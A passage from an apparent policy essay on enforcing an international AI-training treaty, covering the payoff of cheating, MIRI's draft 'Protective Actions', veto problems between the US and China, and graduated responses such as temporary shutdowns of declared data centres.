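Even if they caught every project, cheating would still be worth 12. If they still caught 80% but punished half of the projects they caught, it would be worth −16. On these numbers, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of punishment passes about 29%.

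MIRI's draft sets out possible responses in advance. If the council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, states should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state that takes a Protective Action must explain its purpose and targets publicly and say when it will stop. The other parties, including the target, promise not to retaliate.

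The council could not agree on any of this against the United States or China, because the accused country could veto it, as it could in the Security Council. But the draft lets a single state take Protective Actions on credible evidence without the council's approval. The council reviews them afterwards, again by consensus, so it could not condemn either country for a strike. Enforcement between the two founders would therefore depend on what each was willing to do alone. A government whose territory had just been bombed would also find it hard to keep its promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues say they wrote the right to act into the text because clear consequences deter better, and because written conditions may prevent misuse.

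Others would reply to Iklé that a treaty doesn't need an agreed penalty. The ABM Treaty set no punishment, but the Soviet Union dismantled the Krasnoyarsk radar after Washington made its removal a condition of further arms agreements. That took six years, which is far too slow for AI. Hendrycks and Khoja's point that vague threats can deter also applies here, because a state that cheats can't be sure that others will do nothing.

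Another possible penalty is for the other parties to stop complying too. A state that cheats gains most while the others hold back, so it would lose much of its advantage once they resumed training. This would work fairly well for a treaty meant to keep competition fair, but poorly for one meant to prevent superintelligence, because it would restart the race to build it.

A state might also refuse inspection so that nobody could prove a violation. One response, taken from nuclear inspections, is to treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, or as a violation in itself. This would also hurt honest states with real military secrets, so they would need managed access as an alternative to refusing.

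Automatic penalties are dangerous when most alarms are false. Baker and colleagues instead describe responses that escalate as the evidence gets stronger: a request for an explanation, a closer look at the suspect site or company, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of declared data centres, and partial penalties. Daley similarly suggests starting with extra inspections and then suspending access to markets.

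The shutdown is the most useful of these responses to a fast-moving project. It would not stop a hidden site, but inspectors at declared sites could confirm within hours that the chips there were off. A state with a million declared chips would lose the use of 100 times as many chips as a hidden cluster of 10,000 contains, so it would have a strong reason to open the suspect site quickly. If the alarm proved false, the state could turn its chips back on, though its companies would want compensation for the lost days.
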